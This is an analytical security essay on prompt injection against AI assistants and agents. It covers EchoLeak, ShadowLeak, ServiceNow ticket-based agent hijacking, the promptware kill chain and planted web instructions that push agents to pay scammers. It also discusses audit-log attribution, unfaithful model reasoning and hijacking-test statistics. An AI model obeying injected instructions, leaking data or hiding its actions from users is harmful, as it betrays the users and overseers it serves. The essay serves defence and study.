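The access assumption doesn't fail completely. It allows for an attacker who gets in with an exploit, and EchoLeak did exploit flaws. Aim's researchers got around Microsoft's filter for malicious instructions and its controls on what Copilot's answers could send outside. Microsoft could repair those weaknesses. But a stranger needed no flaw to put text in front of the model, because Copilot is designed to read the employee's mail. The assumption therefore fails most clearly at the step of influencing the assistant. Getting data out also took some fairly conventional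 hacking, though an assistant with weaker controls would presumably have required less.

A related flaw, ShadowLeak, weakens another older defence, a company's monitoring of its own computers and browsers. It affected a ChatGPT research tool that users could connect to their Gmail accounts, and the attack also began with an email containing hidden instructions. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the stolen data would have left from the AI provider's servers, so this monitoring might have recorded nothing. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there is no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

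### Defences that still apply

Least privilege still limits the damage. Copilot could disclose only what the employee could open, so a company that had removed unnecessary access to old files would have had fewer files at risk.

Keeping outsiders' text away from confidential material would also help. Reddy and Gujral recommend that an assistant never combine emails from external senders with internal documents in the same request. David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, favours a similar rule, under which a model processing someone's text has only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email couldn't open the company's files, because the stranger can't. Such restrictions make the assistant less useful. An employee might reasonably want it to compare a customer's complaint with the company's own records, and a strict version of the rule would prevent that.

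Another option is to block the route out. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", discussed EchoLeak in a blog post. He had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, and calls the combination behind them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. An assistant that lacks any one of the three can't leak private data to an outsider in this way. Firewalls that restrict outgoing connections apply much the same idea to ordinary computers.

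Filters that look for malicious instructions are less dependable. They have to distinguish those instructions from the many legitimate requests in business email to find or summarise something. David C warns in particular against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Logging is still useful if it covers the right things. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, and investigating calls that fail, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. In EchoLeak, the attacker could stop Copilot from mentioning the email in its answer, so the employee wouldn't have known where the instructions came from, but a log of the model's full input would have included the email.

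Only Microsoft could apply most of these measures to Copilot. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no setting that a customer's administrators could change would have prevented the attack. Customers who kept using Copilot had to wait for Microsoft to fix the flaw, as router owners do when hackers discover a flaw before the manufacturer does.

### Whether prompt injection can ever be fixed

Microsoft's fix closed the routes Aim had found, but it didn't give the model a reliable way to tell instructions from information. David C wrote in December 2025 that he doubted developers of current models would ever find one.

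David C also warns that if companies build AI into most of their software without planning for prompt injection, they may face a wave of breaches like the one caused by SQL injection, which attackers have used for nearly 30 years. By David C's account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL databases but their developers hadn't protected them. A decade of breaches led to safer default settings, and the attacks are now rare. David C doesn't expect as complete a remedy for prompt injection.

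David C therefore advises designers to imagine that the attacker directly controls every tool the model can use, and to limit what those tools can do with conventional software. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job. David C also advises buyers to be wary of any product that promises to stop prompt injection completely.

Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security staff, similarly writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

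Gruss, who spoke to Goldman six months before David C's article, was somewhat more hopeful. Gruss blamed a basic flaw in the design of agents, which handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Gruss thought a redesign could correct this, either through models that better distinguish instructions from data or through mandatory limits in the applications around them.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews several existing designs of this kind, including one in which a separate model handles all untrusted content. The paper classifies that design as prevention and filters as only reducing the risk, but it also rates the design as difficult to deploy and highly restrictive for users.

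I expect David C to accept much of this reply, because the original argument is about models as they work now and explicitly recommends limits outside the model. It is harder to know whether anyone can build an assistant within those limits that people still want to use.

### The promptware kill chain

If prompt injection can't be eliminated, defenders need to know what an attacker can do next. Security specialists often describe an intrusion as a "kill chain", a series of stages that defenders can try to interrupt. Brodt and colleagues, who include the security writer Bruce Schneier, apply the idea to attacks that work through a model's input, which they call "promptware". Their version has seven stages:

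1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the material that the model reads.
2. Privilege escalation: the model does something that its training or its developer's instructions forbid.
3. Reconnaissance: the model finds out which files, tools and other agents it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text stays in the assistant's memory, or in a stored email or document, and can take effect again later.
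5. Command and control: the assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker over the internet.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, programs or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, takes money or does whatever else the attack was for.

An attack can skip stages or change their order. In a conventional intrusion, attackers normally do reconnaissance before they break in, as Volt Typhoon did, but here the hijacked model can do it for them afterwards.

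In an essay with the same title as the paper, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which researchers put instructions in a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and secretly streamed video of the user. The paper identifies five stages in this attack, which didn't involve reconnaissance or command and control.

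The paper examines 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. According to its abstract, at least 21 crossed four or more stages, although the totals in its table add up to 22. None crossed more than five. The paper calls these "documented attacks", but judging by its references, researchers and security companies carried out all 22 as demonstrations.

In at least one case in the sample, someone did take real money. In November 2024, a person persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. However, Freysa was a public game that invited people to try this, so the money was a prize, and the attack crossed only three stages. The paper also mentions AIXBT, a cryptocurrency bot that lost about $100,000, as an example of promptware. But the headline of one news story the paper cites attributes that loss to a hacker who got into the bot's dashboard,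 which would make it a more conventional break-in.

EchoLeak has four stages by the paper's count, partly because an email waiting in a mailbox counts as persistence. This is much weaker persistence than Volt Typhoon's years of access to its victims' networks. In the paper's data, the share of attacks with four or more stages rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 since then. The increase is good evidence that researchers can now do more with prompt injection. It doesn't show much about what criminals are doing, because researchers choose which attacks to attempt and publish.

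Still, the framework is useful for planning defences. Brodt and colleagues found many measures against the first two stages, only a few against lateral movement or command and control, and none against reconnaissance. Schneier and colleagues conclude that defenders should assume initial access will happen and concentrate on interrupting the later stages. David C gives much the same advice, based on the argument about SQL injection.

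The framework is harder to reconcile with the comparison to living off the land, because Brodt and colleagues classify the attacker's text itself as a kind of malware, and living off the land by definition involves none. Their use of the word is defensible, since the text determines what the software does, but an email like the one Aim sent still contains no malicious program for a conventional scanner to find.

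### Attempts and proven harm in 2026

By 2026, people were also aiming prompt injection at agents outside research laboratories. Google found some of the evidence by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for text meant to redirect AI systems. Many of the early results were harmless, such as articles explaining how prompt injection works. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the company's finding that malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual website owners. A few told visiting agents to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work.

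Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two more purposeful attempts. In one, a website posed as documentation for programming software and contained hidden text telling AI agents to buy a licence for about $3. The site tried to charge human visitors too. Zscaler, a security company, then built its own agent, gave it a simulated means of payment with no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models, four of which paid.

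This doesn't establish that the scam had any victims. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the site had received money, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that none of the payments matched the small sum the site asked for. The site also accepted cards, and card payments wouldn't appear in the wallet's records, so we can't rule out that an agent paid. Amit Banker of Zscaler suspected that the attackers kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits, and recommended that a person approve every payment.

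The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the real site. When Zscaler also showed the models the real DeBank site, none of the 26 accepted the fake as genuine. Without the real site for comparison, two models accepted the fake under some conditions.

Zscaler wrote that its tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact", although they took place in a sandbox. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), part of a public database of AI incidents, goes further and states that the two campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't show any, so anyone who used the database to count harmful attacks would be including an attempt.

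There is better evidence that an attacker's text has influenced a real user's agent. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the company had stopped a customer's coding agent as it tried to install a known malicious package, before any of the malicious code ran. The agent was following a file of instructions that someone or something had left on the customer's computer. Coding agents read such files automatically because programmers use them to explain how a project works.

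It is unclear whether this attacker already had access to the computer. The company's summary for executives suggests that a website planted the file, and its researchers showed in their own test that a website could plant one without a click. But the researchers write that nobody knew how the customer's file had arrived. If other malware put it there, the attacker had already broken in and the access assumption held, but if a website did, the user only had to visit a page.

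In a December 2026 case, the prompts sent to an AI agent came from a company rather than a criminal. A developer was using the agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company that rents out computing services. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some requests came back with text asking the agent for details of the user's computer and for the agent's own operating instructions. The company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts. The developer didn't supply the information, and there is no evidence that anyone's agent did.

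The developer also checked whether someone had tampered with the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own servers, so the text had apparently come from the service the developer had chosen. Authentication could confirm who sent it, but an agent would still have had to decide whether to obey the text.

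## ServiceNow's agents and the log that names the wrong person

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni disclosed an attack similar to EchoLeak. It begins with a support ticket written by a user with limited access, whereas EchoLeak began with an email from outside the company. The attack targeted Now Assist, the AI features in ServiceNow's software, which companies use to handle IT problems and other internal requests. The case shows how hard it can be to work out afterwards who was responsible for an agent's actions.

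### How a ticket could borrow an administrator's access

AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello set up several agents that only an administrator could use. One could read and summarise support tickets, and another could read, create and change records. Costello then created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. As that user, Costello filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it.

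When the administrator started the ticket-reading agent, it followed those instructions. It couldn't change records itself, so Now Assist found an agent that could. The agents copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-privileged user's own ticket, which that user could read. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email data out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

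AppOmni calls this "second-order" prompt injection. The attacker stores the text in a record, and it takes effect when someone else's agent reads it. The attack then has that person's permissions, because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the user who started the task. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* confirms that this is the default. Agents deployed in the same place could also find and enlist each other by default, often without the customer realising it.

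ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. Costello largely agreed, saying in The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. AppOmni reported no real victims, and MIT's AI Agent Index classes the finding as risk research rather than an incident. AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding, since it launched a product that month to protect Now Assist agents from such attacks (AppOmni, 2025), but ServiceNow's reply supports AppOmni's technical account.

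The reply also left each ServiceNow customer to fix the problem by reviewing its own settings, whereas Microsoft could repair EchoLeak for everyone. AppOmni advises customers to require a person's approval before an agent uses a powerful tool, and to check that no other setting overrides that requirement. It also recommends putting agents in separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't enlist one that changes records.

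Approval works only if people read what they are approving. South (2025) warns in the OpenID Foundation paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that users may face thousands of approval requests and start approving them by reflex.

Another option works even when nobody is paying attention. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* describes a setting that limits an agent to the user's permissions that also appear on an approved list. A ticket-reading agent started by an administrator would then get very few of the administrator's permissions. But an agent whose job is to change records would still need permission to change them, so the setting limits the damage without ruling out the attack.

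### One log entry with three explanations

Suppose an administrator called Maria uses agents like these, and a colleague later finds this entry in the log:

| User | Agent | Action | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | Records agent | Update | Ticket 2087 |

The update copied details from ticket 1950, which is confidential. Maria may have asked for this because both tickets describe the same fault. Or she may have asked the agents only to categorise ticket 2087, and the model wrongly classified the tickets as duplicates and merged them. Or Tom, who opened ticket 2087 and can't read ticket 1950, may have written an instruction in his ticket for any agent to copy details from ticket 1950.

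The entry is accurate in every case, because the records agent did update the ticket with Maria's permissions. But a colleague would naturally read the update as Maria's decision, which is correct only if she asked for the copy. If Tom's text caused the update, the entry omits Tom, the only person who wanted it to happen.

Real ServiceNow logs seem to be less consistent than the invented one. AppOmni doesn't report whose name appeared in the log after its tests. In a customer forum post, *Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it instead* (2026), an administrator complained that changes made by one feature appeared under the administrator's name, while changes made by its replacement appeared under "AI". Another customer, in *Why Are AI‑Generated Work Notes Showing Null as the User?* (2026), found "null" where the name should have been. An entry that lists only "AI" wouldn't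 wrongly name Maria, but it also wouldn't show whether the agent was using her permissions.

Workday can instead record both the agent that acted and the employee it acted for, and Snowflake's *Agent identity* describes a similar separation. South argues for this approach because agents often act "indistinguishably from users", which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. Naming both is clearly better than naming only one, but the invented entry already names both Maria and the agent, and it still fits all three explanations.

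Maria also might not have been involved at all, which is an older problem. Knowles (2026), in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, reported on a separate flaw, found by AppOmni, that let an outsider who knew only an employee's email address impersonate that employee and run agents. ServiceNow fixed the flaw and, according to CyberScoop, had no evidence that anyone had exploited it before then. That flaw was a conventional failure to verify a user's identity, whereas in AppOmni's ticket attack the system identified the administrator correctly.

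### The records that would separate them

To tell the explanations apart, Maria's colleague would need her original request, the text the agents read, and the name of whoever wrote it.

| Explanation | Maria's request | Text the agents read | Author of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine request | Copy ticket 1950 into 2087 | An ordinary fault report | Tom |
| Model's mistake | Categorise ticket 2087 | An ordinary fault report | Tom |
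| Injected text | Categorise ticket 2087 | An instruction to copy ticket 1950 | Tom, who can't read ticket 1950 |

The same sentence can be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote it. A colleague with access to both tickets who added a note asking for the details of ticket 1950 would have learned nothing new from the copy, whereas Tom would have learned something he had no right to see.

Even these records won't settle every case. If Maria asked the agents to "sort out" the ticket, people could reasonably disagree about whether copying the details was a mistake. And finding an instruction in the ticket doesn't prove that it made the model copy the details, because the model might have merged the tickets anyway.

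Without them, though, collecting more entries of the same kind won't help. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show this formally in *Auditable Agents*. Suppose a rule says that an agent may copy a confidential ticket only if the user asked for it. Checking the rule requires certain fields, including the user's request. If that field is missing from every relevant step, the correct verdict is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated", however many events the log contains. They admit the result isn't deep, but it means a company has to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

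It can be difficult even to establish which task an action belonged to. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine an agent that reads a document, searches a chat channel, reads a second document, posts a draft to the channel and writes a report. Grouping these actions by time gives one task, grouping them by program gives two, and grouping them by the log's own tracking identifiers gives five. The general proof is short. If no field in the log depends on which task an action belonged to, then moving an action from one task to another leaves the log unchanged, so nobody can recover the right grouping from the log alone. (The paper's shortest example doesn't work, because its two supposedly different groupings contain the same actions, but the proof doesn't depend on it.)

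Mishra and Sharad, who work for Splunk and its parent company Cisco, propose a gateway between agents and their tools that labels each action with the task and the person who authorised it. Maria's colleague could then see everything the agents did during that task. But if Tom's text caused the copy, the label would still name Maria, because the agents were using her authority. Mishra and Sharad say the scheme can't distinguish between intention, error and manipulation.

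Some products already keep much of the necessary evidence. Microsoft's audit log for Copilot records the user, the agent and every file or email that Copilot consulted. It also flags any of those items in which a prompt injection was detected, but an injection that goes undetected gets no flag. The common fields that Microsoft lists don't include who wrote each item, though an investigator could often look that up. TechInformed, describing Microsoft's guide for investigators, reports that audit logs also don't store the full text of requests and answers, which investigators have to retrieve from a separate system.

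ServiceNow's customers may have more trouble. The company's *Agentic AI security and governance* describes activity logs that track agents' actions and the data they access. But customers can't see a table with the exact prompts and responses, according to an unofficial November 2025 answer in a forum thread on *Now Assist* reporting.

Delay doesn't seem to be a good reason for leaving these records out. Nian and colleagues describe a system that checked every tool call before it ran and kept a signed record. This added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to respond. The system still recorded the immediate actor better than the full chain of people and agents behind an action. Privacy is a more serious objection, since a complete record of what employees ask and what their agents read would contain many of the company's secrets and would need protection.

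Researchers are also trying to automate the investigation. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes ways to trace an action back to its source. For a cancelled flight, an auditor might ask which policy permitted the cancellation or where the booking number came from, and the two questions have different answers. *AgentAudit* (2026) presents a tool that labels the likely causes of a failure, including model error and active attack, and can report several at once. Allowing several causes seems sensible, since in the third explanation Tom wrote the text and the model made a mistake by obeying it.

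### Why normal behaviour is a poor guide

The 2024 guidance from CISA and its partners relies heavily on baselines of normal activity. These work reasonably well for Maria, who has working hours, a few favourite tools and systems she never touches, but less well for her agents.

A hijacked agent can look normal. Changing tickets is the records agent's job, and it would have made this change with its usual permissions while Maria was at work. The best clue would probably be that the request was to categorise one ticket, but a tool read another and changed a record. AppOmni recommends looking for such mismatches, and doing so might well have revealed the attack in Costello's test. But Now Assist lets agents enlist each other for tasks they couldn't finish alone, so legitimate tasks will produce unexpected combinations too.

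Mishra and Sharad's version of the idea has the same difficulty. In their example, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales, and the agent then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. Their system could flag that the agent had started using a new kind of data without fresh approval, but it couldn't determine whether the cause was an attack, a vague request or the agent's own initiative.

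Harmless agents can also look like intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined a week of alerts from June 2026 on Windows computers running coding agents. Measured by the number of machines affected, rules about access to stored credentials accounted for 56.2% of blocked actions, and rules about running programs for 28.8%. In one case, an agent tried to download Python from its official website using a built-in Windows tool. Sophos' software blocked it, so the agent tried several variations and then switched to another built-in tool, which the software also blocked.

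Nobody had told the agent to use those tools, which intruders often use to live off the land. Chatty Spider switched tools in much the same way at the law firm. Sophos notes that this ability to change course used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. Coding agents now change course routinely while trying to install something.

Sophos describes the change as "not large yet". It published percentages without totals, so its figures don't show how common these alerts are. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) includes totals from the security company Intezer, Fishbein's employer, which reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers and found that about 73,000, or 0.43%, related to AI tools. Their monthly number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Intezer judged 94.1% of all the AI-related alerts to be noise and 5.8% to be real risks without an attack,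 such as agents running with their permission checks turned off. Roughly 15 alerts, or 0.02%, were real attacks.

The confirmed attacks were phishing emails that used the names of well-known AI companies as bait. None of those attacks involved a company's own agent. This is useful evidence against the idea that hijacked agents were already a common cause of breaches in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence that hijacking was rare, because a hijacked agent doing its usual work might not set off an alert, and if it did, an analyst might dismiss the alert as noise. Intezer sells software that sorts alerts, so it benefits if customers think they have too many.

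Fishbein explains that when a computer did something suspicious without its owner's knowledge, the likely explanation used to be that an attacker had taken it over. Now the investigator first has to find out whether an agent did it.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Sophos suggests narrowing some detection rules when the command comes from a recognised agent or its usual working folder. This would remove many false alarms, but it could also miss a hijacked agent, which is the same program in the same folder. Elastic, another security company, says this leaves analysts with a program that looks trustworthy but starts commands that can look like a serious attack. A broad exemption for agents would repeat the mistake that CISA and its partners found with built-in Windows tools.

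Sophos would therefore keep some rules in force whoever is acting, because reading saved browser passwords is risky even when it isn't malicious. Fishbein recommends running agents in an isolated environment, which limits what they can reach and separates their activity from the employee's. A company could then at least build separate baselines of normal activity for the agent and the employee. The agent's baseline would still be less precise, because it can use different tools for the same request on different days.

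### Whether a model's reasoning reveals intent

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it may be a quicker way to trace an action to its source. If the records agent writes in its reasoning that the ticket's description requires a copy of ticket 1950, Maria's colleague has a strong reason to suspect Tom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information, alongside tool calls and their results. AppOmni's monitoring product also analyses agents' "thought processes".

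Some evidence supports this. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cites research in which models' explanations helped to predict their behaviour. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of three reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing. The study found their explanations substantially more faithful than those of comparable models without that training. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. The study used only one type of misleading hint, on one set of exam-style questions, so its findings may not apply to an agent handling tickets.

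Other results are less encouraging. In a common experiment, researchers add a misleading hint to a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint's influence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that results vary widely with the model and the kind of hint. It also cites work suggesting that models often settle on an answer early and that much of the remaining reasoning has little to do with how they reached it. *Reasoning Theater* concludes that it is still hard to predict when an explanation will leave out the true cause.

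These experiments are relevant to Tom's ticket because a hint, like an injected instruction, is text in the model's input that may change what the model does. It is a useful lead if the model mentions Tom's text in its reasoning, but the text may have had an effect even if the model doesn't mention it.

Researchers also distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, roughly whether someone reading the reasoning can detect a problem (*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, 2026). Reasoning can contain enough clues to reveal a problem without accurately describing how the model reached its decision. Those clues may be enough for a system that only has to decide which actions a person should check, but an investigator about to accuse Maria or Tom needs an accurate account of the decision.

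Even if the model's reasoning were perfectly faithful, it would explain only why the model acted. It might show that the model believed Maria wanted the copy, but her request is better evidence of what she wanted, and the ticket is better evidence of what Tom was trying to do. The reasoning is worth keeping with those records, but it can't replace them.

### What the confused deputy explains better

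Defenders who think in terms of living off the land look at who is using the account. In the invented case, Maria was at work, nobody had stolen her password, and Tom opened a ticket from his own account, as he was entitled to do. A defender who checked whether it was really Maria would get the right answer but learn nothing about the attack.

The idea of a confused deputy is a closer match because it focuses on whose request the agent carried out and whether that person could have done the same thing directly. Tom couldn't read ticket 1950, so the agents shouldn't have read it for him. That's true whether or not the update looked unusual. The confused deputy idea also explains why a log needs to name the author of the text as well as the user and the agent.

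Under ServiceNow's default setting, an agent can be a confused deputy only in the broad sense. Customers can instead give an agent a fixed identity of its own. According to ServiceNow's documentation, such an agent can complete a task even when the user who starts it lacks the necessary permissions. The fixed identity may make the log clearer, but the agent could then also be a confused deputy in the narrow sense, like the one that told an employee everyone's salary.

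The comparison is less useful for predicting what an agent will do next, because the same text won't always have the same effect. An agent that reads Tom's ticket might follow the instruction and copy the confidential details one time, then ignore it the next.

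## Hijacking tests in which the same attack works only some of the time

The effect of Tom's instruction varies partly because the software around a model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model calculates. This undermines the assumption that an attack that worked once will work again.

### Why the same text can lead to different actions

Suppose that after the agent reads ticket 2087, the model has a 20% chance of beginning a tool call to open ticket 1950 and an 80% chance of categorising the ticket as Maria asked. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the first few can determine what the agent does. About one run in five would then copy the confidential details, even with the same ticket, request and settings every time.

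Developers can remove most of this randomness by having the software always pick the most likely token, but an agent still rarely receives exactly the same input twice. Its search may return a new ticket, or the same tickets in a different order, and its memory may hold part of an earlier conversation. Small differences like these sometimes change the model's action.

The model may change as well. Many companies rent a model over the internet, and the provider can update it or change its default settings. Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, had labelled some earlier runs "without thinking", meaning the model acted without first writing out its reasoning. But a change in Anthropic's default settings had turned thinking on. If professional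 testers can miss such a change, an ordinary customer probably can too.

Fable 5.1 comes with classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests. When one detects a possible cyberattack, the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In one set of coding tests, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses to requests meant for Fable 5.1.

### The government tests of January 2025

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early attempt to measure this variability. It describes tests of agents that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is now obsolete, so the results are mainly useful for what they show about testing.

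The institute used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task, such as summarising messages, and comes across text containing an attacker's instructions to do something else. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

One part of the study covered five attacker tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. With one attempt at each attack, the average success rate was 57%. The institute then tried each attack 25 times, and the average rose to 80%.

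The average combines tasks with very different success rates. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the computer, but it seldom completed the mass theft of files. CAISI argues that a low success rate isn't a good reason to ignore such a damaging attack.

The choice of attack mattered even more than the number of attempts. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded in 11% of the office scenarios. The American team, working with Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. A company that had tested the agent only with the old attacks would have thought it much safer than it was.

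### Why the average rose only to 80%

Suppose that an attack has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give the attacker a 9.6% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 63%. So an attack that nearly always fails can become likely to succeed if the attacker can keep trying.

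The formula gives the wrong answer for the 2025 tests, though. With p at 57%, the chance that all 25 attempts fail is less than one in a billion, so the average should have risen to almost 100%.

The mistake is to treat 57% as the chance of success in every scenario, when it is an average over scenarios that differ a great deal. The right method is to apply the formula to each scenario separately, with that scenario's own value of p, and then take the average. The following ten invented scenarios reproduce the institute's two figures:

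| Number of scenarios | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 23% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | 57% | 80% |

Other mixtures would fit the two published averages equally well, so we can't tell from them which is right. But any mixture that fits must include scenarios in which the attack almost never works, however often the attacker repeats it, and repetition makes a difference only in scenarios where the attack works some of the time.

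The invented example also shows why attempts aren't independent when we don't know which scenario we are in. The first attempt has a 57% chance of success. If it fails, the five easy scenarios are ruled out, and the second attempt has only about a 12% chance. Using an average in the formula therefore tends to overstate a persistent attacker's chance of success.

The exaggeration is small when p is tiny in every scenario and the attacker has few attempts. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then roughly k times p, so averaging across scenarios before calculating that chance gives nearly the same result as averaging afterward.

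### 272,000 attempts by human attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer and much larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Gray Swan ran the competition with support from AI developers and the British and American institutes. The agents in the scenarios used tools such as email, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

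An attack succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also hid it in its reply. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user then misses the deadline without knowing anything went wrong.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Claude and GPT models generally resisted attacks better than the rest, but participants beat every model at least once. Successful attacks continued at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, so participants don't seem to have been running out of ideas.

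The results look different when counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Attacks on Opus 4.5 failed 99.5% of the time, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. They succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The simple formula would also have overstated the attackers' success here. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they should have beaten the model in about 30 of the 37 scenarios. They beat it in far fewer, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others and participants didn't spread their attempts evenly. They also changed their text between attempts, so this wasn't a test of one attack repeated many times.

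Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 successful attacks, trying each one against all 13 models, including the model it had originally worked on. Many failed the second time, even against the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Some drop was inevitable, because an attack that works one time in ten will sometimes succeed during a competition and enter the collection, then usually fail when repeated.

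Some of the competition's conditions don't match real life. Participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, whereas a stranger sending an email would have to guess. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally protect the models, and disabled thinking for most models. On the other hand, each attacker had only one message in which to influence the agent.

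The paper therefore describes its rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message. That seems too strong, because the requirement to hide the attack lowered the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, almost twice its headline figure, and sending away a user's files harms the user even if the agent admits it. Someone may also write a better attack later, as the 2025 tests showed.

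### What the 2026 system card adds

For newer models, Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 of the attacks that participants had submitted, choosing ones that worked on several models. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
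| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The formula works well for Fable 5.1 in this test. Five of about 7,100 runs succeeded, or 0.07%, from which the formula gives 0.7% after ten attempts and 1.0% after 15.

The best result for another company's model was 9.2% after 15 attempts, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but the comparisons come from a document by Anthropic, a competitor. The Claude models had their usual classifiers but no filters designed specifically for prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such filters. Anthropic also left out models that recent competitions had targeted, because participants had tailored their attacks to those models.

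A fixed collection of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, so Anthropic also reports tests in which the attacks came from an automated tool or were written for an earlier Claude model. The results for Fable 5.1 vary widely. Each cell in the table below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without injection filters | With extra safeguards |
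|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attack tool | 200 | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attack tool | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

In the first three tests, the extra safeguards were filters that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test also used a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

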